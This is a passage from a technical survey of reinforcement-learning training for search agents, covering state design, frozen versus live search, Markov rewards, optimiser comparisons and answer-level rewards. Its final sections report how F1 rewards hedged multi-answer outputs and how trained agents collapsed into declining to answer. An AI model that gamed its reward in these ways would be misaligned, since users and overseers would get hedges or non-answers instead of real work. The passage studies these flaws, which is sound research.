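| Trained, sub-query only | 31.56 | 32.68 | 29.37 | 30.19 | 30.95 |
| Trained, with history | 32.34 | 33.46 | 29.60 | 30.16 | 31.39 |

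Adding the history to a trained retriever raised the average by 0.44 points. Adding it to the original retriever without training lowered the average, probably because that retriever had learned to encode queries without a history. The same mismatch may explain why the reward fell at the start of HARR's training before it rose.

The gain probably does not come from resolving aliasing. Aliasing should matter most on HotpotQA, whose questions need several searches, and much less on Natural Questions, where one search is often enough. But with the larger retriever, the history added 0.78 points on both. The history may help on both because it always begins with the user's original question, which gives the retriever more information even on the first search. The language model also sees the history when it writes sub-queries, so they may already name the person they refer to, which would leave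 little aliasing to resolve. Zhang, Qin and colleagues give no error bars, so some of these differences may be noise. They also found larger gradients when the history was included, which they take as a sign of a clearer learning signal, but changing the input could by itself make the gradients larger.

### Compressing the history on purpose

HARR adds history to a state that had too little. Chen and colleagues address the opposite problem, a transcript that has grown too long. Their agent, IterResearch, works in rounds and rebuilds its input in each round.

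1. The model receives a workspace $s_t = (q, M_t, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, which contains the question, a report of the findings so far, the last action and the result of that action.
2. It writes its reasoning, a new version of the report $M_{t+1}$, and its next action $a_t$, which is either a tool call or the final answer.
3. If the action is a tool call, the program runs it and obtains a result $o_t$.
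4. The program discards the old workspace and the reasoning, and builds $s_{t+1} = (q, M_{t+1}, a_t, o_t)$.

For the film question, the report is empty at first and the model searches for the film. In the second round, the workspace contains the film's page, and the model writes the director's name into the report and searches for the director. By the third round, the film's page is gone, and the model answers from the report and the director's biography.

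The workspace stays about the same size however long the run lasts. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters in this format, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a context limit of about 40,000 tokens. It averaged 49.1 per cent on six sets of hard research questions. An agent that kept its whole transcript averaged 36.5 per cent, even with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

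The state may not account for all of this 12.6-point gap. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether the transcript agent was also trained with reinforcement learning. If it was not, that difference could account for at most 3.6 points, because IterResearch already averaged 45.5 per cent after imitation alone. The recorded runs that the agents imitated also matter, since the transcript agent's average rose to 41.9 per cent when runs from IterResearch replaced part of its training data.

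Chen and colleagues avoided both complications with a test that involved no training. They prompted two existing models to work either in the IterResearch format or with a growing transcript. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches, the IterResearch format scored 12.7 points higher with OpenAI's o3 and 19.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V3.1. This is good evidence that the format itself helps on long tasks.

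It also makes much longer runs possible. On 200 BrowseComp questions, raising the turn limit from 2 to 2,048 increased accuracy from 3.5 to 42.5 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but from 5.5 to 50.1 per cent according to its results section. At the highest limit, the agent used about 80 turns on average. In the main BrowseComp test, it wrote about 376,000 tokens per question, excluding tool results, which is roughly nine times its context limit.

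The workspace has the Markov property by design, since the next workspace depends only on the present one, the model's output and the tool's response. Chen and colleagues also claim that the workspace contains everything relevant to the decision, which is Xu and colleagues' second condition, but the design doesn't guarantee this. Each tool result stays in the workspace for one round, so whatever the model leaves out of the report in that round is lost unless the agent searches for it again.

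Losing a detail is harmless if it never matters, but the model has to choose what to keep before it knows which details will matter. Suppose that, according to the film's page, the credited director replaced someone else halfway through, and the model records only the credited name. Three rounds later, another clue in the question fits only the first director, whose name is no longer in the workspace. A detail that does enter the report can still be lost in any later rewrite. If it survives each rewrite with probability 0.99, it survives 80 of them with probability about 0.45.

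Qualifications are also easy to lose. In one of the paper's examples, about a rare beetle, the report says that adult males "appear to be non-feeding", but the final answer a few lines later says that they do not feed at all. This did not affect the choice of answer, and the search results were still in the workspace, but in a longer run, later rounds would have had only the report. Chen and colleagues argue that compression filters out early errors, which is plausible, but an error that gets into the report remains after the source that could have exposed it is gone. Their experiments measure accuracy and length but not what the reports omit.

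### Evidence from puzzles with an explicit state

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, argue more broadly against using the history as the state. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models more consistent at tasks they could already solve in a few of many attempts, and seldom gives them new abilities. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, however, did discover new strategies through reinforcement learning. Yuan and Xie attribute the difference to what each system receives as its state, which is the current board for a game program and a growing record of its own actions for a language model.

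Their simplest example is a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. The correct action moves the agent to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained two small neural networks on this task. The one that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, but the one that received the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000. The first network has only ten different inputs to learn about, while the second has to learn that many different action sequences lead to the same position.

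The main experiments use three puzzles: Sudoku, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and Futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. Yuan and Xie trained language models with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle, varying only the input. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by a model with four billion parameters.

| Input to the model | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
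| Starting board and all moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Every board and all moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

On Futoshiki, the model given the current board solved 11 per cent of the puzzles at least once in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning and 85 per cent afterwards, so it learned to solve many puzzles that it had previously failed in every attempt. The model given only the starting board and the moves improved from 5 to 7 per cent.

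Yuan and Xie support these results with two bounds on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Both bounds contain a term for how well the learner's own attempts cover what the best policy does. If the input is the action history, the learner has to cover whole sequences, so this term can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The lock, for example, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten actions. If the input is the state, the learner has to cover only state-action pairs, of which the lock has 20.

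In practice the state often has to be estimated, for example by a second model that predicts the next board. This adds the term $2H^3\varepsilon_P$ to the bound, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon_P$ is the chance that the estimate of a transition is wrong. For ten steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, this term is 20. The total reward in the analysis cannot exceed 10 over ten steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. The estimate has to be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful, and a summary written by a language model, like IterResearch's report, may not be accurate enough.

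The first row of the table has no real counterpart in retrieval. A search agent's transcript contains both its actions and their results, so the second row is the closest comparison. Most of the gain on Sokoban and Futoshiki had already appeared by that row. The further step to the current board alone still added between 6 and 31 points, and this is the evidence relevant to search agents.

Even that comparison favours short states, because a puzzle board is a complete, exact summary of the past and a simple rule updates it after each move. No such rule picks out the sentences of a retrieved page that will matter later. Yuan and Xie also prevented their models from reasoning in writing before each move, because a model that reasons tends to work out the board for itself. A search agent normally reasons in writing, so it can keep a running summary within the transcript. Yuan and Xie suggest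 applications in programming, mathematical proof and revising drafts, where the current code, set of lemmas or draft is a natural state.

A state that is sufficient in theory can still be a poor input for learning. Working outside language modelling, Xu and colleagues give a procedure that finds the smallest valid state when the causal relations between the variables are known. In their experiments, neural networks trained on this minimal state often did no better than networks trained on ordinary input, and sometimes did worse. Performance improved when the networks also received some redundant history and could learn which parts to use.

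### What no transcript contains

Even the full transcript leaves out some relevant facts, the most important being whether the collection contains the answer. Suppose a search for the director's biography returns nothing useful. The transcript is the same whether or not the biography is in the collection, but the agent should act differently in each case. It should try another query if the biography is there, but if not, further searches are a waste and it should answer from memory or admit that it doesn't know.

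Zhao and colleagues measured how often this happens in a standard training set-up. Many search agents train on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, with questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. That copy lacked at least one supporting document for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions in their study (37 per cent).

These figures can be put into the running example. Let the biography be in the collection with probability 0.63, and let each search find it with probability 0.75 if it is there. After one failed search, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is there as

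$$\frac{0.63 \times 0.25}{0.63 \times 0.25 + 0.37} \approx 0.30.$$

If the two searches fail independently, the probability that the collection contains the needed material is about 0.10 after the second failure. A third search would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for any search of a complete collection. An agent can learn such probabilities from experience, but they will be right only for the collection it trained on.

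Unanswerable questions can do harm in training because models can often answer them correctly even when no trajectory can find the evidence. GRPO gets a training signal only from groups with unequal rewards, so a question has no effect if every trajectory fails or every trajectory succeeds. Zhao and colleagues found that, under outcome-reward training, the model answered 1,697 of the 3,321 unanswerable questions correctly at least once. For 831 of these, every trajectory was right. The other 866, about 10 per cent of the whole training set, produced groups with both right and wrong answers.

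In those mixed groups, the advantage may largely reflect which trajectories guessed well. A trajectory that searched carefully, found nothing and answered wrongly gets a negative advantage, while one that recalled the answer gets a positive one. When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and retrained, exact match rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four training methods they compared. When they instead removed the affected questions, the results of training on the old and new collections differed by only about 1 point or less. This makes it fairly certain that the missing documents caused the larger difference.

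The reward was the same throughout. Relying on memory is a sensible policy when a third of the evidence is missing, but it is a mistake to train an agent under those conditions for use with a more complete collection. The policy that is optimal in training is wrong for that collection because the transition probabilities are different.

### Frozen, simulated and live search

A frozen collection is cheap to search and gives repeatable results, but its documents can be missing or outdated. *SearchGym* (2026) describes cases in which the collection contradicts the reference answer, so an agent that reads the collection correctly gets no reward.

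The live web is much more complete, but it is expensive and it changes. *SearchGym* calculates that one pass through 30,000 questions, with eight trajectories per question and three searches per trajectory, requires 720,000 calls to a commercial search engine. If a page disappears from the search index halfway through training, the same state and action lead to a different result than before, and neither the transcript nor the workspace shows why. Strictly, the agent then faces a series of slightly different decision processes. Adding the date to the state would help with questions about recent events, but it would not show what the index contains that day.

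A simulated search engine avoids both the cost of live search and reliance on a fixed collection. *ZeroSearch* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to write documents in response to queries. The trainer can request useful or noisy documents, and the method makes the results harder to use as training proceeds. This gives the designer direct control over the transition probabilities. But the documents come from the model's parametric knowledge, so they may be false or unlike what a real search would return. Running the simulator also requires GPU servers.

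*ZeroSearch* reports better results than agents trained with a real search engine. Wan and colleagues found the opposite when they tested published agents on ten question sets using the live web. The average scores were:

| Agent | Training environment | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroSearch | Simulated search engine | 18.8 |
| R1-Searcher | Static or simulated | 40.8 |
| Search-R1 | Frozen Wikipedia copy | 50.9 |
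| DeepResearcher | Live web | 56.6 |
| ASearcher | Live web | 57.6 |
| WebSailor | Live web | 66.8 |

Wan and colleagues' table can't establish their conclusion that live search during training substantially improves performance, because the agents also differ in training questions, algorithms and length of training. DeepResearcher, for example, was trained for only 34 steps, while Wan and colleagues' own basic agent, which scored 61.4 per cent, was trained for 320. The test also favours agents trained with live web search, so ZeroSearch's very low score may have as much to do with unfamiliar tools at test time as with simulated documents during training. The comparison also comes from a company that was presenting a competing agent.

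A more controlled comparison found a much smaller difference. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which deals with questions about images and text, trained the same agent for one epoch with either a local copy of Wikipedia or live Google search, keeping all other settings identical. Live training scored 1.88 percentage points higher on average, but local training was about 13 times faster. One epoch may be too short to show the benefits of live search, and the agent also received rewards for intermediate steps, which may have made it less dependent on the search results. Still, the result suggests that most of the gap in Wan and colleagues' table comes from something other than the live web. Together with Zhao and colleagues' result, it makes repairing a frozen collection look like a better first step than paying for live search.

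### Rewards that depend on the past

The Markov property applies to rewards as well as transitions. Suppose a designer deducts 0.1 whenever the agent repeats a query. If the state is the whole transcript, this reward satisfies the Markov property because the earlier query is in the text. IterResearch's workspace includes a report but only the last action. If the agent sent the same query three rounds ago and the report doesn't mention it, the workspace looks the same as if the query were new. Because of this state aliasing, the same action in the same state can earn rewards that differ by 0.1, and the agent can't tell which to expect.

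The remedy is to add the missing information to the state, either as a list of past queries or as a counter. How much this enlarges the state depends on the penalty. A fixed penalty for every search requires no counter. If the penalty starts with the sixth search, the state needs one counter, and if it depends on how often the agent has looked up each fact, the state needs a counter for each fact. In the running example, counting up to three lookups per fact increases the number of states from four to 16. With ten facts, the number increases from 1,024 (2¹⁰) to about a million (4¹⁰).

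In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks a Markov reward can express, given that it depends only on the present state and action. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, where the rankings may be partial. For each of these three types, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task in a finite environment, or establish that none exists.

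One of their examples has two states and two actions, and is easy to restate as a search task. An agent looks up one fact and then another, each time using either a curated archive or the open web. The state records only which fact comes next. The designer considers every policy equally acceptable except using the web for both facts.

No Markov reward makes exactly the three acceptable policies optimal. If archive–archive and archive–web are both optimal, the two sources must be equally good for the second fact. If archive–archive and web–archive are both optimal, the sources must be equally good for the first fact. Web–web, the unacceptable policy, must then be optimal too.

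The designer could settle for a penalty $c$ on each use of the web, which would make the four policies worth 0, $-c$, $-c$ and $-2c$. The unacceptable policy ranks last, but the agent learns to avoid the web altogether, which the designer never asked for. Recording in the state whether the first fact came from the web solves the problem exactly, because the penalty can then apply only to a second use of the web and the three acceptable policies are all worth 0.

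Enlarging the state in this way is a fairly general remedy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that Abel and colleagues later resolved one of their own counterexamples with a simple procedure for constructing states. Other limits depend on the kind of goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should avoid risk, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as on what does.

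A designer can also reduce repeated queries without a counter by discouraging long runs in general. Chen and colleagues train IterResearch with a discount factor of 0.995 per round, so each redundant search lowers the reward for every earlier step by half a per cent. Training with the discount gave an average of 18.0 turns, compared with 19.1 without it, and slightly higher average accuracy (49.1 against 48.3 per cent). The discount requires no memory of past queries, but it penalises a useful new search as much as a repeated one.

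## What the formulation buys, and which gains depend on it

Formulating a pipeline as a Markov decision process makes certain training methods available: learning from final answers alone, estimating the value of a single decision, and trying alternative decisions to find examples worth imitating. The formulation doesn't improve the pipeline's answers by itself. Some of these methods would work just as well if the Markov property failed, and some of the gains that papers report come from the training data or extra computation.

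### Training on the final answer

A policy-gradient method needs only questions with reference answers, not examples of good searches. Over many runs, it raises the probability of queries that usually precede right answers.

Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 in this way on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested it on those two datasets and five others. They gave no reward for searching itself, but their 7-billion-parameter model searched more often as training went on. The table gives average exact match over the seven datasets.

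| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| One retrieval, no training (RAG) | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Better of two prompted search agents | 0.255 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 from the base model | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |
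| Search-R1 from the instruct model | 0.325 | 0.385 | 0.433 |

The paper's headline gains are relative improvements over untrained RAG of 41 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model (0.431 against 0.304) and 20 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model (0.325 against 0.270). In the 41 per cent comparison, the agent started as a base model, while the RAG baseline used the instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions. When both use the instruct version, the gain is 27 per cent.

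The two smaller models scored lower when prompted to search in a loop than when given a single retrieval, so being able to make several decisions didn't help until the model had learned to make them. Reinforcement learning on the same questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.181 to 0.276 without a search engine, and to 0.431 with one. The comparison lacks a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer after one fixed retrieval. Such a model would have both the documents and the training but make no decisions about searching, so its score would show how much those decisions add.

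### Crediting single decisions

Suppose the agent has correctly identified the film's director and now needs the director's birthplace. It will be right with probability 0.9 if it searches and 0.6 if it relies on memory. If it searches and then misreads the passage, an outcome reward gives the sensible search the same negative advantage as the misreading. The decision process defines a state before each decision, so a trainer can go back to that state and estimate each action's expected return separately.

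Leng, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *DecEx-RAG*, do this with rollouts, which are trial completions of a run. Their formulation resembles DeepRAG's, but they also train the wording of sub-questions and queries. To evaluate action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, a program lets a model complete the run $n$ times from that point and averages the results:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(\text{rollout}_i),$$

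where $v$ is a score for the final answer, such as F1. Leng and colleagues call this quantity a reward. In the terms used so far it is an estimate of the expected return, so adding it up over the steps of a trajectory would count the same final answer several times. They avoid this by using it only to rank alternatives at the same step.

They set $n$ to 4, so the estimate is rough. If the rollouts in the birthplace example are independent, searching ranks above memory about 73 per cent of the time, the two actions tie 20 per cent of the time, and memory ranks higher the rest of the time.

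More rollouts would reduce these errors, but the estimate would still measure how often a run ends in a right answer, not whether the step was sound. After a useless query, the model can still recall the birthplace 60 per cent of the time. Leng and colleagues found that some runs with mistaken intermediate steps scored well, and they responded by increasing the number of rollouts, which makes the average more precise but doesn't fix this problem.

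DPO trains the model on the resulting preferences. Preferences between decisions (stop or continue, search or rely on memory) mainly reduced the number of searches. Preferences between wordings improved accuracy slightly more, and leaving out either kind lowered performance.

*RAG-Gym* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) judges steps without rollouts. At each state, GPT-4o ranks several candidate actions by whether another search is necessary, whether the query is precise and useful, and whether it repeats an earlier one. *RAG-Gym* keeps only the runs that end in a correct answer and trains a scoring model on their rankings. When the agent answers questions, it proposes several actions at each step and takes the highest-scoring one.

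In the current version of the paper, agents guided by a scoring model trained on GPT-4o's rankings reached an F1 of 57.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Agents guided by a scoring model trained on rollouts reached only 49.6, while a baseline that used only outcomes reached 55.6. Xiong and colleagues attribute the low rollout score to cases where the agent searched for irrelevant material but answered correctly from memory. This can't be the whole explanation, because the outcome-only baseline also depended on final answers. Noise in the rollout estimates may have contributed. GPT-4o's rankings also add the judgement of a stronger model, and that benefit comes from the labels, not the decision process.

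### Searching over alternative decisions

Once a program can return to an earlier state, it can build a tree of alternative decisions and keep the best path as a training example. Guan and colleagues do this in DeepRAG, where the tree branches between searching and relying on memory.

DeepRAG reports 21.99 per cent higher accuracy without stating what it was compared with. The figure matches the mean of its relative gains over the best baseline on two models. With Llama-3-8B, DeepRAG averaged 47.67 against 42.13, a gain of 13.2 per cent. With Qwen-2.5-7B, it averaged 41.62 against 31.81, a gain of 30.8 per cent. These averages combine exact match and F1 scores on five question sets. Both baselines relied on prompting alone. The Llama baseline received retrieved documents and eight worked examples, and the Qwen baseline let the model decide whether to retrieve.

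There is some evidence that fine-tuning on the questions alone doesn't explain the gain. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama baseline with retrieval on the same data, its average fell from 42.13 to 33.93. But that model learned from different text, so their experiments on which path through the tree the model should imitate are a closer control. The averages below use F1 for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA and exact match for the other three sets. The first average is recalculated from the scores for each set.

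| Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|
| Best baseline, no training | 40.3 |
| Imitates paths chosen at random | 40.6 |
| Imitates the paths with the most retrievals | 41.1 |
| Imitates the paths with the fewest retrievals | 44.6 |
| Fewest retrievals, then preference training | 46.6 |

The model that imitated random paths did hardly better than the untrained baseline, although it also learned from text that a language model had generated in the tree. Choosing the path with the fewest retrievals added 4 points, and training on preferences between searching and memory added another 2. Nearly all of the gain in this experiment therefore came from comparing alternative decisions.

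The rule for choosing among paths did not hold in another set-up. Leng and colleagues tested the same choice and found the opposite. Imitating the paths with the most retrievals worked best, and imitating those with the fewest made the model rely too much on memory. Their retriever compares meanings, while the one Guan and colleagues used matches words, and the two studies also used different language models.

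Trees also become expensive quickly, because every branch needs its own rollouts. Leng and colleagues prune the tree as they build it:

1. The program samples the decision to stop or continue several times. If more than half of the samples favour stopping, the run ends.
2. Otherwise the model proposes several sub-questions. The program estimates the value of each by rollouts and keeps the best.
3. The model answers that sub-question from memory in several ways, and the program estimates the value of each answer. If the best value exceeds a threshold, it keeps that answer and skips the search.
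4. If not, the model writes several queries, and the program keeps the one with the highest estimated value.

They count $(4k + 3knl)\,l$ expansions for $k$ candidates per decision, $n$ rollouts per candidate and a depth of $l$. This growth is quadratic in the depth, although they call it linear. For $k = 3$, $n = 4$ and $l = 4$, the formula gives 624 expansions, compared with about 332,000 for the full tree. Pruning cut the average time per question from 743 to 135 seconds without making the data noticeably worse. Models trained on pruned data averaged 36.6 per cent exact match, compared with 36.3 per cent for models trained on the same amount of unpruned data.

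For the main test, Leng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on data from 3,000 questions. It averaged 43.7 per cent exact match on six question sets, against 37.4 per cent for a version of Search-R1 they trained on the same number of questions. The advantage was 15.3 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 10 on PopQA, but zero on Natural Questions.

Two differences make this comparison hard to interpret. A larger, 30-billion-parameter model generated most of the text in the trees, so the smaller one was partly learning to imitate a better model. Search-R1 had no such model to imitate, and it trained on far fewer questions than it did originally. On the five test sets that both papers used, the best 7-billion-parameter agent from Jin and colleagues averaged 43.7 per cent and DecEx-RAG 42.5. The test questions may not be identical, but the figures suggest that DecEx-RAG needs fewer training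 questions and does not reach a higher final accuracy. It also needs more computation. At 135 seconds each, 3,000 questions take about 112 hours if the program handles them one at a time.

### Which methods use the Markov property

GRPO with an outcome reward gives a single advantage $A(\tau)$ to every token of a trajectory. Leaving aside clipping and the division by length, the update for that trajectory is

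$$A(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) = A(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where $h_t$ is everything the model has read and written so far. The right-hand side depends only on the probability of the whole trajectory. The trainer compares complete runs for the same question and makes the better ones more likely, just as it would if the agent had made a single choice among runs. The environment's probabilities drop out even if the search engine's response depends on the entire past, and the trainer never estimates the value of a state. The update would therefore be equally valid without the Markov property. The same is true of REINFORCE with one terminal reward and no discounting, because the return $G_t$ is then the same at every step.

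State aliasing still limits what the agent can achieve, whichever method trains it.

PPO does use state values, but how much it relies on them depends on a setting. It usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation,

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1. If $\lambda$ is 0, the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone, and the critic's prediction for the next state stands in for the rest of the run. This is sound only if that state contains everything that affects the rest of the run. If $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel. With a single terminal reward $R$, what remains is

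$$A_t = R - V(s_t).$$

The critic then supplies only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias.

In the running example, suppose the critic's only input is the number of searches so far, and the agent always searches twice but repeats its first query half the time. The agent's accuracy is 0.81 after two different queries and 0.54 after a repeated one, so the critic learns to predict the average, 0.675, after two searches. It also predicts 0.675 after one search, because the second query is equally likely to be new or a repeat. With $\lambda = 0$, new and repeated second queries both have an advantage of 0, so the agent cannot learn to prefer new ones. With $\lambda = 1$, their average advantages are +0.135 and −0.135, respectively.

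Jin and colleagues set both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ to 1 when training Search-R1. The Markov property holds for Search-R1, but its training makes almost no use of that property.

Rollouts and tree search also rely on states, because the program has to try one action from a state, then return to that state and try another. This works if the saved state is enough to resume the run with the same chances of success. When the state is the full text and the collection is fixed, the program only has to reload the text. Resuming is harder when the environment keeps something outside the state, such as a search index that changes between attempts. The step rankings in RAG-Gym depend on a similar assumption, since GPT-4o ranks possible next actions using only the question, the earlier queries and the documents.

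### The optimiser comparison

If Search-R1's gains don't depend on state values, methods that ignore them should do about as well as PPO. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO. It kept Search-R1's training data, retriever and exact-match reward, but used a prompt that does not ask for written reasoning. The third column below is recalculated from the paper's scores for each question set.

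| Method | Overall accuracy as published | Mean of the seven sets | Mean searches as published | Searches, single-hop | Searches, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.425 | 1.35 | 1.02 | 1.68 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 0.422 | 1.97 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 0.422 | 1.44 | 1.03 | 1.84 |

REINFORCE's published average is 1.5 points higher than PPO's, but the two averages appear to have been calculated differently. The REINFORCE and GRPO figures each equal the mean of two group averages, one for the three single-hop sets and one for the four multi-hop sets, while the PPO figure equals the mean of all seven sets. When averaged the same way, the three methods are within about 0.003 of each other.

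The difference in the number of searches does not depend on the averaging. On single-hop questions, PPO's agent searched about twice and the other two about once, and all three answered 51 or 52 per cent correctly. Exact match gives the same reward for a correct answer after one search as after two, so it favours neither. How many searches the agent learns to make depends on the course of training, and with no repeated runs it is impossible to tell whether PPO regularly leads to more searching.

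Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's extra searches to bias in the critic. But they took their PPO settings from Search-R1, and if these included $\lambda = 1$, errors in the critic would add noise to the update, not bias. They also attribute REINFORCE's success to its lack of a baseline, but their appendix describes sampling five responses per question to estimate a baseline. PPO used only one response per question, so the methods differed in more than their update rules.

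Results also vary a lot between set-ups. Xu and colleagues obtained 0.403 when they reproduced Search-R1 with its original prompt, whereas Jin and colleagues had reported 0.431. This 0.028 gap is far larger than the differences between the three optimisers. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the optimisers were further apart, at 0.328 for REINFORCE, 0.315 for GRPO and 0.297 for PPO. When Jin and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO on four starting models, GRPO was about 0.01 ahead on three and 0.081 behind on the fourth. There is better evidence that GRPO can be unstable, since both groups saw its reward collapse during training.

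Ignoring state values therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy in these experiments, as expected from the argument above. However, the agents searched only about twice per question at most. On a task with 80 turns, a single advantage for the whole run would give much less information about any one query, and a good critic might help far more. The comparison also does not test PPO with a lower $\lambda$, which relies more on the critic's predictions.

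### Gains that need no sequence of decisions

The first version of the RAG-Gym paper applied the same process supervision to several kinds of pipeline, including some that make no decisions about searching. All used Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the average of F1 on three multi-hop sets and accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Pipeline | No training | Imitating preferred actions | Preference training (DPO) | Scoring model |
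|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 33.1 | 38.9 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| One retrieval (RAG) | 46.5 | 50.9 | 49.9 | 55.6 |
| ReAct | 45.0 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 56.5 |
| Search-o1 | 51.8 | 55.2 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| ReSearch | 54.7 | 56.5 | 58.8 | 62.4 |

ReAct is a prompt format in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Search-o1 adds summaries of the retrieved documents, and Xiong and colleagues' ReSearch looks for support for claims in its own draft answer. The paper's headline improvement of up to 25.6 per cent corresponds to ReAct's rise from 45.0 to 56.5 with the scoring model. On HotpotQA, ReAct's F1 rose from 41.09 to 53.05.

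The single-retrieval pipeline gained 9.1 points from the scoring model, about as much as the three search agents (7.7 to 11.5). That pipeline always searches with the user's question, so the scoring model can only choose among answers. Much of the search agents' gain may therefore come from generating several candidates and picking a good one, which takes extra computation on every question and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. With preference training, which does change the weights, the search agents gained somewhat more than the single-retrieval pipeline (4.1 to 6.7 points against 3.4). This is modest evidence that learning to make better search decisions helped.

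Under all three optimisers, the 3-billion-parameter agents of Xu and colleagues settled on exactly one search per question. They still averaged between 0.297 and 0.328, compared with 0.270 for untrained RAG with a model of the same size in the study by Jin and colleagues. The gain could have come from better queries, better reading of the documents or answers in the expected form, but not from deciding when to search again.

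The evidence that sequences matter is stronger for larger models. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Jin and colleagues trained from the base model beat untrained RAG by an average of 0.161 on the four multi-hop datasets and 0.083 on the three single-hop datasets. If the benefits that need only one search are about the same for both kinds of question, roughly half of the multi-hop gain comes from searching in sequence.

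## Rewards for the final answer: exact match, word overlap and declining to answer

Most of the agents described so far were trained only on a score for the final answer. Lin and colleagues list exact match and F1 among the outcome rewards in use. These two treat wording and doubt differently, but neither gives credit for declining to answer.

### What exact match and F1 pay for

One question in Xu and colleagues' experiments is when Nigeria's capital moved from Lagos to Abuja, and the reference answer is "12 December 1991".

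| Agent's answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 1991 | 1 | 1 |
| December 12, 1991 | 0 | 1 |
| 1991 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 December 1992 | 0 | 0.67 |

Exact match gives no reward for a correct answer worded differently from the reference. An agent can therefore raise its score by learning how references are usually phrased, without getting more facts right. F1 gives partial credit for shared words, but it can score a wrong full date higher than the correct year alone.

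F1 can also reward hedging. Suppose two one-word answers are equally likely to be correct. Guessing one gives an average F1 of 0.5. Listing both gives a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so F1 is always 2/3, while exact match is 0. If the two answers are not equally likely, listing both still gives a higher average F1 than guessing one, as long as the more likely answer has a probability below 2/3.

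In the running example, the agent remembers the director's birthplace correctly with probability 0.6. If one other town accounts for the remaining 0.4, naming both towns raises the expected F1 from 0.6 to 0.67. This also reduces the benefit of searching, because a search that raises the probability to 0.9 now adds 0.23 to the expected F1 instead of 0.3. The flaw is in the behavior that maximizes the reward, so a perfect training run would produce the list.

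### Training on F1

Xu and colleagues, who also compared REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO, tested these rewards using PPO and a prompt that does not ask for written reasoning. The table shows averages over seven question sets for models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. The last row shows results for a repaired version of F1, described below.

| Reward in training | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
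|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

The models trained on F1 scored lower than those trained on exact match, even when measured by F1. F1 training therefore missed a policy that earns more F1, so a flaw in the policy that maximizes F1 can't explain the result. With the larger model, exact-match training also gives higher F1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which supplied the training questions.

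Training on F1 also made answers longer. Over the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, answers averaged 2.85 words (assuming length was measured in words), compared with 2.42 under exact match. The extra words could be alternatives, fuller names or filler. Xu and colleagues partly blame this bias towards longer answers for the lower scores, but the repaired reward contains the same F1 term and gave the best results, so the extra length probably did little harm.

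The bigger problem was that training collapsed. The overall score dropped sharply when the agent stopped answering, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer held fairly steady. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance. They attribute it to the reward, which is zero for both a missing answer and a wrong one, so the agent learns to avoid the effort and risk of answering.

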